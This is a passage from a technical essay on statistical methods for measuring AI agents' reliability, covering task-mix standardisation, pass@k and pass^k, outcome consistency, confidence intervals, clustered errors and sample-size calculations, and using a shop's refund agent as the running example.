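The ratings may still be worth keeping. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to criticism of two very large surveys on COVID-19 vaccination, argues that Meng's correlation doesn't help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. If the agent's true success rate fell from 90% to 80% and customers' habits stayed the same, the rating score would drop from 60% to 40%, which is the right direction but twice the true change. But if the shop redesigned its rating button and satisfied customers became twice as likely to click, the score would rise from 60% to 75% with no change in the agent. The ratings are useful for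 deciding where to look, but a small random sample is a much better way to find the success rate.

### A fixed mix of requests

A random sample can still mislead someone comparing two periods if the mix of work changes. The refund agent's success rate falls from 90% to 85% if complex requests rise from 20% to 40% of its work, even though it handles each kind of request as well as before.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) also separate the effect of the tasks from that of the agent. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the first task makes up 75% of requests, the overall success rate is 35%. Swapping the proportions would raise it to 65%. They also warn that running more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix.

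Standardisation removes the effect of the mix by calculating what the success rate would be if the proportions were fixed:

standardised rate = m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + …,

where m is the chosen share of each kind of request and p is the agent's success rate on it. Suppose the shop's new sample contains 60 simple requests, of which 57 pass, and 40 complex ones, of which 28 pass. The raw rate is 85%. Standardised to the old mix it is 0.80 × 57/60 + 0.20 × 28/40 = 90%. This is a weighted mean in which each simple episode has a weight of 0.80/0.60 = 1.33 and each complex one a weight of 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. If the shop had also graded complaints more often, it would first use inverse-probability weights to estimate the rate for each kind of request.

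Someone has to choose the mix of requests, and that choice can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose a competing agent succeeds on 92% of simple requests and 80% of complex ones. The refund agent is slightly ahead at the old mix, by 90% to 89.6%, but behind at the new one, by 85% to 87.2%. The competing agent moves ahead once complex requests exceed about 23% of the work. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), which compares methods for finding the right skill for an agent to use, reports the same effect in real data. Changing the weights on two kinds of query changed which method ranked first, even though every prediction stayed the same.

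The shop should therefore fix its reference mix before it sees the results. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks for agents, sets weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for its three task levels in advance and also reports the plain average over all 220 tasks. The separate rates are worth reporting too, since a standardised 90% could also come from 96% on simple requests and 66% on complex ones. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) similarly found that, in language models that predict users' decisions, gains on statements that users went on to fulfil offset losses on statements they didn't.

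Standardised rates help show whether the agent's performance has changed, but a manager often needs to know how many requests are failing. The fall to 85% means 300 failed requests a week instead of 200. The customers who made those requests need help whether the agent or the mix of requests caused the fall, so the unstandardised rate is the right one for deciding how many employees to assign to refunds. It is also the right one for telling customers what service they received.

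### Simpson's paradox

A change in the mix of requests can even make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the shop switches to a new model that succeeds on 96% of simple requests and 74% of complex ones, and complex requests rise to 40% of the total at the same time. The new model is better on both kinds, yet the overall success rate falls from 90% to 87.2%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern that holds within each of them.

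In a well-known medical example, treatment A for kidney stones succeeded more often than treatment B on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). But it succeeded less often overall (78% against 83%), because doctors used it mostly for large stones, which were harder to treat.

Separate success rates for each difficulty group are reliable if the difficulty of the work was settled before the agent began, but they can mislead if the agent's behaviour affects how the work is labelled. Suppose the shop labels a request "complex" when the conversation runs past ten messages, and a new configuration asks so many needless questions that the share of long conversations doubles to 40%. If the success rates within each group stay at 95% and 70%, the overall rate falls to 85% while the standardised rate stays at 90%. The standardised rate is misleading here because the agent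 caused the change in mix, and standardising hides the resulting decline.

The shop can avoid this by classifying each request before the agent replies, using the customer's first message and the order record. The groups also have to capture the differences that matter. If complex requests become harder because the shop has started selling furniture, dividing requests into simple and complex won't reveal the change.

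### Recent weeks and older ones

To estimate how the agent is doing now, the shop can give recent weeks more weight. A moving window averages the last m weeks equally and ignores everything earlier. Exponential weighting keeps a running score instead:

Sₜ = a·yₜ + (1 − a)·Sₜ₋₁,

where yₜ is the latest week's pass rate and a is the weight on it. The week before has a weight of a(1 − a), the one before that a(1 − a)², and so on. Engineers also use charts of this running score as alarms, but here it serves only as an estimate.

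The effective sample size follows from Kish's formula. Over a long record the weights add up to 1, and their squares add up to

a²[1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)⁴ + …] = a²/[1 − (1 − a)²] = a/(2 − a).

Dividing 1 by this gives (2 − a)/a periods. With a = 0.25, the score carries as much information as 7 equally weighted weeks, or 700 of the shop's grades.

A smaller a makes the score steadier but slower to reflect changes in the agent. The average age of the evidence is (1 − a)/a weeks, so if the success rate is falling by one point a week, the score will be (1 − a)/a points too high. The last column of the table combines this error with the random error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

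| Weight on newest week | Effective sample size | Standard deviation | Lag error at 1 point a week | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (latest week only) | 1 week | 3.0 points | 0 | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 3 weeks | 1.7 points | 1 point | 2.0 points |
| 0.25 | 7 weeks | 1.1 points | 3 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.1 | 19 weeks | 0.7 points | 9 points | 9.0 points |

Of these four weights, 0.5 works best for an agent in steady decline. For an agent that hasn't changed, 0.1 works best of the four, but weighting the whole record equally would work even better. No single value of a is right for both, and the shop usually doesn't know which kind of agent it has.

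A window of m weeks has the same effective sample size and the same average age as exponential weighting with a = 2/(m + 1), so a 7-week window matches a = 0.25, but the two respond differently to a sudden change. If the success rate drops from 90% to 80% overnight, the exponential score averages 87.5% after one week and the window 88.6%. After seven weeks the window has reached 80%, while the exponential score is still at 81.3%. The window's score can also rise when performance hasn't changed, because an unusually bad week has dropped out of it.

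### Whether old failures should fade

Both methods make old failures count for less, and eventually for almost nothing. The main argument for this is that the agent may have changed since those failures. Pan and colleagues want owners to retest after a change for the same reason. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of a company's evolving agent, warns that stored verdicts from past test runs can become outdated. It recommends recalibrating after material changes to the agent's models, prompts, tools or execution system, or after sustained shifts in its results.

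These are reasons to discount earlier evidence after a change, though, and elapsed time is a poor indicator of change. In the earlier case, where the shop switched to a new model at the start of week 9, an exponential score with a = 0.25 still puts 32% of its weight on the old model at the end of week 12. It also discounts week 9, which is as good a guide to the new model as week 12. Equal weights on the 400 grades since the switch would avoid both problems. If the shop has changed nothing in 12 weeks, and its requests and other conditions are the same, an agent that mishandled gift cards in week 2 will probably still mishandle them, so the shop has no reason to discount any of the 1,200 grades.

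Fading old episodes makes more sense as protection against changes nobody recorded, such as a vendor silently updating a model. Even then, it must apply to successes as well as failures. If the shop halved the weight of failures more than four weeks old but kept old successes at full weight, an agent with a steady 90% success rate would score 93%.

Fading does the most harm when failures are severe. Pan and colleagues note that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. With a = 0.25, a failure in week 1 has about 4% of the weight of a new one by week 12. If that failure was a refund paid into a stranger's account and nobody has fixed the cause, the danger hasn't changed, yet the owner could improve the agent's score by waiting. Pan and colleagues treat a change to the software or its policies as a repair, and the owner has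 to check its effect by comparing performance before and after. By that standard, the misdirected refund should stay on the shop's list of open problems until someone has repaired the cause and tested the agent on similar requests, even after many good weeks.

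## Average success and consistent success

An average success rate can't show whether an agent would get the same result if it tried a request again, whatever weights it uses. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of the shop's requests. One fails whenever the customer paid with a gift card, as a tenth of customers do, and succeeds otherwise. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any request.

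If the shop notices that an agent consistently fails on gift-card refunds, it can send those requests to employees and leave the rest to the agent. It can't do this with an agent that fails at random, because it can't predict which requests will fail. However, a second attempt will usually correct a random failure, if somebody notices it, while asking again won't get a gift-card customer a refund from the first agent.

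### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

Let p be an agent's chance of success on one attempt at a particular task. If it makes k independent attempts, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Outcome consistency measures how far the results agree with each other:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)².

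The consistency measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. To score an agent on many tasks, a team calculates the measure for each task and averages the results.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails gift-card requests | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| The shop's refund agent | 90% | over 99.9% | 54% | 0.68 |
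| Fails any request one time in ten | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 |

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users need them to work every time. Using pass@k also assumes that failed attempts do no harm and that somebody can recognise the successful one. It doesn't suit an agent that pays refunds, because a shop can't pay eight refunds and then keep only the best one. Outcome consistency means little without the success rate, because it scores regular failure as highly as regular success. An agent that never paid a correct refund would score 1.

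Researchers first used pass@k to evaluate models that write code. Milletarì and Kundu credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has policy rules and tools for reading and changing a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

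Milletarì and Kundu also show that pass@k can miss an improvement. They compared the language model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, further training that rewards successful attempts. On 104 banking support tasks, its average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Across the benchmark's five business scenarios, the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

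### Why the average is not enough

If the refund agent's chance of success were 90% on every request, its pass^8 would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. But it succeeds on 95% of simple requests and 70% of complex ones. Averaging p⁸ over the two kinds gives

0.80 × 0.95⁸ + 0.20 × 0.70⁸ = 0.531 + 0.012 = 54%.

The same thing happens for any mixture of easy and hard tasks. Because the curve of pᵏ bends upward, averaging pᵏ across tasks gives a result at least as large as raising the average p to the power k, and the two are equal only if p is the same on every task. The 54% figure assumes that difficulty doesn't vary within the simple requests or within the complex ones. If some simple requests nearly always succeed and others often fail, pass^8 will be higher. It can reach 90% if the agent always passes 90% of the requests and always fails the rest. An agent with a 90% average can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere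 between 43% and 90%.

Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt, which passes three attempts in a row 42% of the time. The 42% figure is correct for a single task. If 75% is an average over tasks of different difficulty, the chance of passing three in a row could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

An agent's average success rate also limits its outcome consistency, which can't fall below 0.64 if the agent succeeds 90% of the time, or below 0.96 if it succeeds 99% of the time. One objection to measuring consistency is that sufficiently capable agents will be consistent anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time can have a consistency anywhere from 0 to 1, which supports their reply.

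All these formulas assume independent attempts. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs can share conditions, such as a prompt template or the state of a cache. If the shop made all eight attempts during a fault in its payment system, they would probably all fail. Shared conditions raise pass^k above the figure implied by the average success rate, so the paper recommends investigating any large gap before treating the attempts as independent.

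### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Suppose the shop runs one request n times and c of the attempts succeed. The unbiased estimator of pass^k is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. It gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. "Unbiased" means that the estimates would average out to the true value over many repetitions. The matching estimator of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

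With few runs, a single estimate can be far from the truth. If the true chance of success is 90%, pass^8 is 43%. In ten runs, ten successes give an estimate of 100%, nine give 20%, eight give 2%, and fewer give zero. Over many sets of ten runs, these estimates average 43%, but none of them is close to it, so the method is useful mainly for averages over many tasks. It also needs at least k runs per task, so three runs are too few to estimate pass^8.

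A simpler estimate is (c/n)ᵏ, which puts the observed success rate into the formula. It varies less, but Milletarì and Kundu show that it is too high on average. In the ten-run example, it averages 55%. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this bias, although more runs per task reduce it.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced the benchmark that Milletarì and Kundu used, nevertheless reports the simpler estimate, calculated from 20 runs per task, because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. Those zeros make it hard to compare models on difficult tasks. The simpler estimate helps only a little when successes are rare. For a task with 4 successes in 20 runs, it gives a pass^5 of 0.03% instead of zero.

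Outcome consistency has a similar bias if a team calculates it from observed success rates. The refund agent's true consistency is 0.68, but estimates from five runs per request would average 0.74, and estimates from three runs would average 0.79. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if both come from the same number of runs per request.

Grading errors can lower pass^k. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of successes at random, an agent that always succeeds will have a measured pass^8 of 66%. When grades are scores, the result also depends on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, ranks agents by pass^3 with a pass mark of 0.75. Pass marks of 0.70 and 0.80 gave similar rankings, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.89 (1 means an identical order). With a pass mark of 0.90, the correlation was 0.74.

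### Consistency in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues, who proposed the outcome-consistency measure, presented their results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

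Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where it could. Reasoning models don't let users change this setting, so the team used the providers' defaults. Results can vary even at zero because of rounding in the calculations and changing loads on the provider's servers. The team warns that agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

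Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar types of action from one run to the next but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while an overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability but not safety, rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

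On 25 November 2026, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard still listed 15 agents and no models newer than those in the paper. It also describes a correction to the consistency formula, which originally gave zero to every task with mixed results. The correction makes the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, out of date. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which succeeded on 16.7% of tasks, scored 0.80 for consistency, the fifth-highest of the 15.

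The tracker has a page for each model, including *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Their figures are consistent with three runs per task, although the paper describes five. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 attempts. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all three results agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the last two columns of this table can be calculated.

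| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

Claude 3 Haiku has a fairly high consistency score because it failed most tasks every time. GPT-5.5's score is only 0.07 higher, a difference of two tasks. Yet GPT-5.5 passed about 70% of tasks on all three attempts (pass^3), compared with at most 12% for Claude 3 Haiku, which is a large improvement for anyone who needs an agent to work every time. On these tasks, the finding that consistency has lagged behind accuracy therefore depends heavily on the measure, and would be much weaker with pass^3. GPT-5.5 was still unreliable on about a fifth of the tasks it solved at least once.

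*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one category, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it passed each task on all three attempts or on none. In another, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the highest was 11.1%. The paper concludes that these failures recur across attempts. A low pass^3 alone can't establish that, because an agent that succeeded at random one time in five would also have a pass^3 near zero. A low pass@3 would be better evidence that an agent was failing the same tasks each time.

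### Open-ended work

Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. They add that an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt less well to unexpected obstacles, and they let users leave similarity of steps out of the consistency score.

This objection doesn't apply to outcome consistency in the same way, because the formula uses only the grades. A writing assistant that produced eight different good stories would score 1. But the measure can still favour the wrong agent when a person chooses the best of several attempts. Suppose the shop asks an agent for eight drafts of an apology letter and an employee picks one. An agent with a 50% chance of writing each draft well has an outcome consistency of 0, but at least one of its eight drafts will be good 99.6% of the time. An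 agent that always writes well about late deliveries and always writes badly about damaged goods has an outcome consistency of 1, but if half the letters concern damaged goods, the employee will have no usable draft half the time.

The case for consistency is much stronger for refunds. Two customers with the same claim should get the same decision, and nobody reviews several attempts before the shop sends the money.

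### When live tasks do not repeat

If each live request is graded only once, the gift-card agent, the refund agent and the agent that fails at random would all have an overall pass rate of about 90%.

The shop can get more direct evidence by replaying past requests in a test environment. The environment needs a copy of the order database as it was at the time, a payment tool that moves no money and, if the agent asks questions, a simulated customer. The shop should reset the agent's memory before each attempt. Even then, the simulated customer may be more patient or clearer than the real one.

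Two attempts per request are enough to estimate outcome consistency. The two results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), so the estimate is 1 minus twice the share of requests whose two results differ. If the shop replays each of 200 requests twice and the results differ on 32 of them (16%), the estimate is 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.68. This avoids the upward bias that comes from using observed success rates in place of p.

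The shop should choose the requests at random. Anthropic recommends turning failures that users report into test cases, which helps a team check that it has fixed them. But a set made only of past failures would make the agent look less reliable than it is on ordinary requests.

Replays also help compare two configurations. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) labels each task by whether the agent solves it on every run, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose label changes. Suppose that after the shop switches models, 12 requests become consistently successful and 3 no longer are. If the switch had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

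If the shop can't replay requests, it can group similar live ones, such as partial returns on discounted orders, and treat them as repeated attempts at one task. Remaining differences between requests in a group will look like inconsistency in the agent, so with plenty of grades per group this method tends to understate consistency. With all requests in one group, the refund agent's estimated pass^8 is 43%. With simple and complex requests in separate groups, it is 54%, and finer groups would bring it closer to the true figure. But the shop would soon run short of grades, since dividing its 1,200 grades among 60 groups would leave only about 20 in each.

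## How much a small number of graded episodes can show

If 18 of the 20 grades for a group of similar requests are passes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). The 95% is how often ranges calculated this way contain the true rate, not the probability that this particular range does.

A Bayesian credible interval does give such a probability, but it depends on the choice of prior, which assigns a probability to each possible success rate before any grades come in. Suppose the shop starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then sees 90 passes in 100. The rate then has a 95% probability of lying between 82.5% and 94.4%, and a 91% probability of being above 85%.

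Both kinds of interval allow only for chance, not for a lenient grader or a biased sample.

### Four ways to calculate the interval

The usual method is the normal approximation. The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped curve, which gives

p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed pass rate. If every episode passes, p̂ is 1, the square root is 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

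Wilson's method, from 1927, avoids this by calculating the spread from each candidate rate θ instead of the observed one. It keeps every θ for which

|p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96√(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Solving for θ, with z = 1.96, gives the interval

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper-Pearson method calculates a 95% interval from exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a pass rate if, at that rate, a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If an agent passes 10 of 10 episodes, the lower limit is the rate θ for which θ¹⁰ = 0.025, or about 69%. The method guarantees that its intervals will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are usually wider than necessary.

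The fourth method is the credible interval described above. With a uniform prior, s passes and f fails give a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution for the success rate, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution.

| Method | 90 passes in 100 | 10 passes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 84.1% to 95.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 82.6% to 94.5% | 72.2% to 100% |
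| Clopper-Pearson | 82.4% to 95.1% | 69.2% to 100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 82.5% to 94.4% | 71.5% to 99.8% |

The refund agent, whose true success rate is 90%, would pass ten episodes in a row about 35% of the time. If the shop graded only ten episodes, 95% intervals from the normal approximation would contain the true rate just 65% of the time, compared with 93% for Wilson's method. With 100 graded episodes, those figures would be 93.2% and 93.6%. But for an agent with a true success rate of 98%, intervals from 100 graded episodes would contain the true rate 87% of the time with the normal approximation and 95% with Wilson's method.

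### The dispute over the normal approximation

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the normal approximation for language-model evaluations with many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. They drew 100 true success rates at random from 0 to 100% and simulated 200 evaluations of each at four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the existing grades many times to see how much the average varies, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Wilson's method and the Beta method performed well at every size.

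The test favoured the Beta method, because the simulation drew its success rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. A Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average whenever its prior matches the distribution of true success rates. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) accordingly says the result holds when one can specify an appropriate prior. When Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that mostly did very well or very badly, the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true success rate at least as often as those from the normal approximation.

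They accept that the approximation usually works when its assumptions hold, but they don't say how large a sample must be for it to be safe. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

Later simulations support their advice on single scores but not all of their advice on comparisons. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, along with small random subsets of real benchmark results. For single scores, Wilson's interval and a Beta interval with a slightly different prior did best, so Wilson's interval is a sound default for the shop's weekly score. Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items. For two models tested on the same items, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

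### Episodes that fail together

All four methods assume that the grades are independent. They may not be if several requests from one customer concern the same damaged order, or if a payment outage makes many refunds fail at once. Related grades carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

The loss follows from the variance of a sum. Suppose a sample of n episodes consists of g groups of m episodes each. Every grade has variance v, and any two grades in the same group have correlation r. The sum of one group's grades has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv, because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of rv. The groups are independent, so the average of all n grades has variance

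g[mv + m(m − 1)rv]/n² = (v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect, which also comes from Kish's work on surveys. For 100 episodes in groups of four with a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The sample then gives as much information as 100/1.9, or about 53, independent episodes. If 90% of the episodes pass, Wilson's interval widens from 83–94% to roughly 79–96%.

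Grading more episodes from the same groups soon adds little information. If the shop graded 40 requests from each of the same 25 customers, its 1,000 grades would give only as much information as about 79 independent ones. Grading more requests from those customers could never raise that number above 25/0.3, or about 83. Grading requests from new customers would add far more.

The shop's sampling avoids most of this problem. If the reviewer draws each episode separately from the week's full list, the usual variance formula holds for her estimate of that week's success rate, even if some customers made several requests. The design effect applies if she picks 25 customers and grades four requests from each. Dependence also matters when the shop uses one week to predict others. If an outage ruins 200 of the 2,000 requests, about 10 of the 100 graded episodes will show it. That proportion is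 right for the week, but when predicting other weeks, the shop should treat the 10 failures as evidence of a single outage.

Groups are seldom the same size in practice. Miller's 2024 paper brought clustered standard errors, an established method in the social sciences, to language-model evaluations. A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an average. The clustered version adds a term for every ordered pair of different grades in the same group:

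SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ),

where ȳ is the average grade. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions were worth only about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

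Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu (2026) studied this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using public results from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. The correlation within a project was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random. Resampling whole projects, the bootstrap counterpart of clustered standard errors, gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because a sample from one project contains no information about how projects differ.

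Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for average success back to between 93% and 98%. The shop could likewise estimate r from past weeks. Part of the correlation may reflect task difficulty, since the median correlation within projects fell from 0.034 to 0.012 when Qiu adjusted for it.

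Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates when several agents use the same model, because such agents tend to fail on the same cases. If the shop had a second copy of its agent check each refund, and each copy missed 10% of errors, 1% of errors would get past both only if their mistakes were independent.

### Differences between identical runs

An agent run twice on the same tasks will usually get two different scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this difference on SWE-bench Verified. They paired three models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran each pair ten times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

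The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then the agent worded its next step slightly differently in each, searched different places and got opposite results. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. This is a better guide than the range, because the range over ten runs is typically about three standard deviations.

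Repeated runs still miss one source of uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from different attempts at the same task, from data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. If q is the agent's chance of success on a task, then

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The first term on the right is prediction noise and the second is data noise. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Including variation from the choice of the 500 tasks would raise the standard deviation to about 2.1 points, so the repeated runs captured only about half of the variance.

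For the refund agent, the equation is 0.09 = 0.08 + 0.01 if difficulty varies only between simple and complex requests. If the shop replayed 100 random requests five times each, the standard deviation of the average would fall from 3 points to 1.6. More replays of the same requests could not take it below 1 point. For the agent that always fails gift-card requests, all the variance is data noise, so replays would not reduce it.

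An agent's score on a single task can vary greatly from run to run. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality index still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because gains on some scenarios largely offset losses on others.

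One run can rank agents if their scores are far enough apart. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds. But average scores ranged from 12% to 36%, so the top two agents and the last one kept their places in every round.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents, each with two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of the six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. All the runs used one task, so the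 figures may differ for other work.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 85%. It will call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For that, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in all. With n episodes in each period and a true difference of δ,

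n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

= 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 683.

At 100 grades a week, each period would have to last about seven weeks. Because δ is squared, detecting a small change takes far more grades than detecting a large one.

| Fall from 90% to | Grades needed in each period | Weeks in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 200 | 2 |
| 85% | about 680 | 7 |
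| 88% | about 3,840 | 38 |

The shop's 12 weeks of grades are therefore slightly too few to reliably detect a five-point fall. Comparing the first six weeks with the last six would detect it about 75% of the time. If the fall came with the new model in week 9, comparing the 800 earlier grades with the 400 later ones would detect it 67% of the time.

Comparing one week with another would detect the fall only 19% of the time, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A significant difference would overstate the fall, because with 100 grades a week only an observed fall of more than about nine points is significant. These figures assume a single planned comparison. Checking every week until a difference appears would raise the rate of false alarms. Dependence between grades also raises the number needed; with a design effect of 1.9, the shop would need about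 1,300 in each period.

Pairing can reduce the number of requests. If the shop replays the same requests in a test environment under the old and new configurations, a hard request counts against both, and its difficulty partly cancels out. Miller's formula for the number of requests is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²ᴬ/K + σ²ᴮ/K) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance, across requests, of the difference between the two configurations' chances of success. The prediction noise is σ²ᴬ for configuration A and σ²ᴮ for configuration B, and K is the number of attempts at each request.

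Suppose the new configuration succeeds on 92% of simple requests and 57% of complex ones, or 85% overall. Then ω² is 0.0016, and the two noise terms are 0.08 and 0.108.

| Design | Requests | Attempts per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 683 | 683 |
| Same requests, one attempt each | 595 | 595 |
| Same requests, five attempts each | 123 | 615 |

Pairing alone helps little here, because most of the noise comes from chance within each attempt. Running five attempts per request sharply reduces the number of requests needed, but not the number of attempts to grade. This is useful if test requests are hard to build and a program does the grading. Pairing helps much more when agents are consistent. If the old configuration always failed the same 10% of requests, and the new one always failed those and another 5%, about 150 requests with one attempt each would be enough.

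Wang found a larger benefit on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison of two typical models needed a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many attempts reduced it to between 2 and 4.

Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, because his worked example needs 969 to detect a three-point difference. However, the example contains an arithmetic error. If two scores each have a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of their difference is 1/12, but Miller gives 1/9. Correcting this reduces the number of questions needed to 727.

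*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes paired and clustered intervals and power calculations, all using methods that are decades old.

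## Combining sparse records from related tasks, agents and versions

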